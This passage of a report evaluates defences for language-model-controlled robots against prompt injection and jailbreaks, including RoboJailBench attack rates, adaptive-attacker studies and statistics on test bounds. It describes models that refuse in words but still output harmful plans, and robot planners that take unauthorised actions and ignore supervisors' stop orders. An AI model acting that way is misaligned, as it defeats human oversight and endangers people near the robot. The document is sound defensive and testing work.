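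Finally, the gateway needs sole access to the robot's actuators (its motors and locks). The wheel controller should accept commands only from the gateway, or from navigation software that the gateway supervises, over a connection that no other computer can use. Technicians' remote controls and the maker's app should go through the gateway too. Until a maker provides this, owners can put the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. Mayoral-Vilches gave Unitree's customers this advice, but warned that they might have to hack their own robots to secure them properly.

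Only the emergency stop should bypass the gateway, because it has to work when the gateway has failed. It should be a physical button wired to the safety controller and able only to stop motion.

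## How should these defences be tested, and do the tests suffice?

A test of a defence has to measure its effect on ordinary work as well as on attacks. Suppose the hospital tries three versions of its delivery robot, each on 100 attacks and 100 legitimate deliveries, with these invented results:

| Robot | Attacks that succeed | Deliveries completed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 | 98 | 57% |
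| Gate | 2 | 95 | 96% |
| Always stops | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Judged by attacks alone, the robot that always stops is the best of the three. The combined score corrects for this. It is the harmonic mean of security s, the share of attacks that fail, and utility u, the share of deliveries completed:

score = 2su / (s + u)

The score is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks stopped and the share of deliveries completed, so it is zero if either share is zero. But it weights the two equally. A robot that stops 90% of attacks and completes every delivery scores 94.7%, the same as one that stops every attack and completes 90% of deliveries, so the hospital needs to see both shares.

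### What a fair test reports

A fair test gives at least these results:

- the share of attack attempts in which the robot carried out an unauthorised action;
- the share of legitimate tasks it completed;
- the share of legitimate actions the defence rejected;
- the delay the defence added;
- the same figures against an adaptive attacker, who observes the defence's responses and changes the attack.

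Testers should score what the robot does, because the model's reply can be misleading. Huang and colleagues describe attacks in which a model refuses in words but still produces the harmful plan.

Tests also need to separate the defence's effect from the planner's. In AuthGuard-R's 240 live trials, the planners stayed within the mission 131 times without help from the gate. Chepuri and Srivastava left those trials out when they scored the gate, which rejected the other 109 actions. Reporting 240 blocked attacks would have credited the gate with the 131 attacks that the planners resisted on their own.

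Task completion and false rejections also need separate measurements. Chepuri and Srivastava count a legitimate action as completed once the gate accepts it, so their completion and false-rejection rates always add up to 100%. But a robot can have every command accepted and still fail its task, for example by arriving late. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) criticise evaluations that ignore how defences affect legitimate users. Using 279,000 prompt attacks and a set of harmless requests, they found that defences such as system prompts can make an application less useful even when they block no requests.

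An average delay can hide rare long pauses. If 99 checks take 50 milliseconds each and one takes five seconds, the average is about 100 milliseconds, but the robot may spend those five seconds in a lift doorway. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend reporting the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles, both in normal use and while the gate is rejecting repeated attacks, but their own results include no timings.

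### What a run without failures shows

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Result with no failures | Trials | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
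|---|---|---|
| AuthGuard-R rejects a legitimate action | 7 | 35% |
| Dorzhiev's filter blocks a harmless command | 20 | 14% |
| RoboPAIR gets past RoboGuard on the real Jackal | 35 | 8.2% |
| AuthGuard-R accepts a planner's unauthorised action | 109 | 2.7% |

If the true failure rate were 2.7%, testers would still see no failures in 109 trials about one time in 20. The test of Dorzhiev's filter doesn't rule out a false-block rate at which a robot that receives 200 commands a day could have 28 of them wrongly blocked. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%.

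The bound also assumes that future attempts resemble independent random draws from the tested ones, but attackers look for weaknesses and reuse any they find.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a study of software agents, Jain, Hartmann and Li set three attacking models against three defending models in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw each response and could change its approach, while the defender treated every message as a new conversation. The attack success rate was 0–1% on the first round but 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds.

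Repetition alone could explain much of that rise, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>15</sup>). The uneven results across scenarios are better evidence that attempts are not interchangeable. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate, 8.3%, but in one scenario attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 7% each for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The published totals imply that this scenario, one of 21, produced about a third of the successful attacks on Opus, and an attacker who had found it would have no reason to try the others.

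The choice of attacker also matters. Together, the three attacking models found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. AuthGuard-R's adaptive trials tested each planner only against attacks from a second copy of the same model, so the attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen planner came from another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### How adaptive attackers changed earlier results

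Defences that perform well in published tests can fail when attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared in 2026 at USENIX Security, a major computer-security conference.

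The 12 defences were of four kinds: special prompts, training against known attacks, filters, and checks that rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. None of the systems they defended was a robot. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, so their result shows that these defences can fail but not how little computing power an attacker would need to defeat them.

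This is a strong reason to doubt low attack success rates for robot prompts and filters if those rates were measured only with fixed messages. It is not direct evidence about gates that enforce a signed mission, because none of the 12 defences worked that way. An adaptive attacker would look for a missing rule, a misread action or a way around such a gate, and few robot tests have included that kind of search.

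### Why repetition says little about a fixed rule

AuthGuard-R's gate is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same mission, action and conditions. Repeated trials help measure a planner, whose output varies, but testing a deterministic gate requires a wide variety of actions.

The 109 rejected actions came from only five of the six kinds of attack on the planners. Neither planner ever proposed an unapproved tool or sensor, so the only reported attack on the rule against using them was one action the researchers wrote by hand.

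More trials also can't reveal an error in the rule if testers judge the results by that same rule. Testers working from the mission that lacked its battery condition would have counted the robot's return to base as authorised every time. The 2.7% bound therefore doesn't cover mistakes in the mission.

To find such mistakes, someone who didn't write the mission should work out from the nurse's request what the robot may and may not do. Testers can also remove one rule at a time and check that at least one test then fails. If none does, the tests don't cover that rule. The excavator study similarly compared versions of the gateway with different checks missing.

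### When layers fail together

Developers often justify several imperfect layers by multiplying their failure rates. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, multiplication gives 1%, but this is correct only if their misses are independent. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

| Chance that the second filter misses what the first missed | Attacks that pass both |
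|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% (independent) | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the same inputs defeat both filters, so the second adds nothing. An adaptive attacker will look for exactly those inputs.

Layers can share a weakness. In Dorzhiev's filter, the second model never received the messages that the first stage had passed as clean. It might not have caught the attacks among them anyway, because it was Llama-3-8B, which had followed two of the three original attacks every time when used as the planner. Two filters may also have been trained on the same collection of attacks. A mission gate and a collision check apply different rules, but both can fail if they take the robot's position from the same faulty source.

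Extra layers can still help. Pfister and colleagues found that layered defences worked well in their tests of language-model applications. But testers have to measure the benefit on the complete system, by sending the same attacks through every layer and recording which layers miss each one.

Adding layers can also block more legitimate commands and increase delay. If two filters each block 5% of legitimate commands, together they block between 5% and 10%, or 9.75% if their mistakes are independent. When one runs after the other, their delays add up.

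### RoboJailBench

Separate studies use different robots, attacks and definitions of success, which makes their percentages hard to compare. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared test for jailbreaks of the models that control robots and cars. It contains 590 images, each with one harmful and one harmless request that would be possible in the scene. In one pair, the harmful request is to smash a water bottle against a counter, and the harmless one is to put it away in a drawer.

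The researchers took 500 images from existing collections and generated the other 90 to cover 18 categories of harm evenly, including collisions, crushing, secret recording and theft. They based these categories on industrial safety standards, Asimov's laws of robotics and accident reports.

With no jailbreak, the five models tested rejected 88.4% to 98.3% of harmful requests and accepted 94.9% to 99.5% of harmless ones. The team then tried four jailbreak methods on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model made for robots. The team tested the model alone, with a prompt reminding it that its decisions affect real people, and with RoboGuard. The table pools the published results for all 590 images.

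| Test | No defence | Reminder prompt | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual deception succeeds | 75.3% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| RoboPAIR succeeds | 56.3% | 53.4% | 35.9% |
| Contextual jailbreak succeeds | 21.9% | 8.6% | 19.3% |
| Safety misalignment succeeds | 9.0% | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| Model or defence accepts harmless request | 93.7% | 98.0% | 100.0% |

Conceptual deception, which describes a harmful act in innocuous terms, was the most successful attack. RoboGuard made no difference to it on any of the six sets of images, but reduced RoboPAIR's success by about a third. That is far less than the drop from 92.3% to 2.3% in its developers' simulations.

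The two RoboGuard results aren't directly comparable. RoboGuard normally uses the robot's own map, but Yeke and colleagues had a model generate one from a single image. They also changed RoboGuard's list of robot functions and removed the one for asking questions. They report that RoboGuard sometimes lost important words, such as "boiling", when it turned a request into a plan.

The scoring also favours RoboGuard by counting the undefended model's refusals only when they improve the results. An attack on RoboGuard counts as successful only if the model alone had also accepted the request, so RoboGuard gets credit for the model's refusals. The model refused 6.3% of harmless requests too, but RoboGuard's perfect score on harmless requests leaves these refusals out, although a complete robot would include both the model and RoboGuard.

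In RoboJailBench, a model responds to a still image with "okay" or "deny", and no robot moves. A verbal refusal would therefore count as secure even if the model went on to produce the harmful plan. The benchmark is useful for comparing how models judge harmful requests, but it can't measure protection against a harmless-looking diversion such as the one to Station 103.

### EmbodiedGovBench

Another benchmark, *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), tests whether robots respect permissions. In one example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug it can't see, which may be in a cabinet that the robot needs a supervisor's approval to open. If the robot opens the cabinet without asking and completes the task, an ordinary benchmark would give it full marks, but EmbodiedGovBench records an unauthorised action.

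The experiment used 125 simulated household scenarios, 25 for each of five problems: restricted actions, worsening conditions such as a degraded sensor, recovery from faults, software upgrades, and human intervention. In about a fifth of the scenarios, no choice satisfied every rule, so no system could get a perfect score. The researchers built four systems to compare. The unauthorised calls reported below come from the scenarios about restricted actions, and the overrides come from those about human intervention.

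| System | Unauthorised calls | Human overrides detected | Tasks completed, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that picks actions likely to work | 4.7% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Planner that considers only task success | 34.1% | 0% | 89.6% |
| The same planner with permission and other checks | 0% | 100% | 69.6% |
| Planner that writes its own control code | 34.1% | 56% | 88.0% |

The checks eliminated unauthorised calls, but the robot completed 20 percentage points fewer tasks. Some of that loss was correct behaviour, because the scenarios with human intervention account for 9.6 of the 20 points, and in some of them the supervisor had told the robot to stop. The two systems that ignored every override completed all of those tasks. A fairer measure of usefulness would leave out tasks that the robot was right to abandon.

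The comparison also depends on the researchers' choices, since they wrote the permission rules and built the system that enforces them. The first planner in the table made few unauthorised calls largely because the researchers had given it low success estimates for unfamiliar actions, which often happened to be restricted. All four systems scored almost perfectly on recovery, so the recovery scenarios did little to distinguish them.

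Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown a high score predicts fewer incidents in real use. Their experiment supports checking permissions in software outside the planner, but it doesn't measure how well those checks withstand an injection, because no attacker plants instructions.

### Who has tested what

Most of the evidence for these defences comes from their designers. The table covers several defences from earlier sections and includes only the published tests described there.

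| Defence | Designers' own tests | Tests by others |
|---|---|---|
| Dorzhiev's filter | Simulated robot, five models | None found |
| AuthGuard-R | Python prototype without a robot, two small models | None found |
| Excavator gateway | Simulated excavator, scripted proposals in the loaded tests | None found |
| RoboGuard | Simulation and a real wheeled robot | Obi and colleagues; Yeke and colleagues |
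| Progent and CaMeL | Software agents | *AgentDyn*; *Adaptive Evaluation* also retested Progent |

Designers often know best where to look for faults in their own systems, but when they run the tests, they also choose the attacks, the legitimate tasks and the definition of success. The outside tests generally found larger drawbacks or weaker protection than the designers' own tests did.

These were new tests under different conditions, and some came from teams with a competing system, so they don't show that the original results were wrong. A replication would repeat the original experiment with the same robot, tasks and attacks, and none appears to exist for any robot defence in the table. Dorzhiev has published the code and data for the filter, so another team could repeat at least that study with little effort.

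Tests on physical robots also cover some kinds of defence more than others. RoboGuard, Safety Chip and ROSClaw's validator have all been run on physical robots, and all three mainly restrict dangerous movement. There is much less physical evidence for defences that check a person's authority. The survey by Liu and colleagues found a similar imbalance among 61 records of defences. Many addressed actions and robots in operation, while relatively few addressed long-term memory, networks or trust between robots.

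Attack rates measured on small or old planners soon go out of date. A mission gate's rules don't depend on the planner, but a stronger planner may describe actions in ways the normaliser has never handled, and a stronger attacking model may find gaps that a small one missed. The gate therefore needs new tests when either model improves.

No published study appears to test a full set of these layers on a physical robot against outside attackers who can adapt to them. Before letting its robot carry medicine, a hospital could run a modest test of this kind with empty packages on a closed floor. The attackers should include people who didn't design the defences, and should be free to attack through the settings page and the robot's network as well as printed notices. The robot should also make ordinary deliveries on days without attackers, so that the hospital can count how often the defences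 disrupt normal service.
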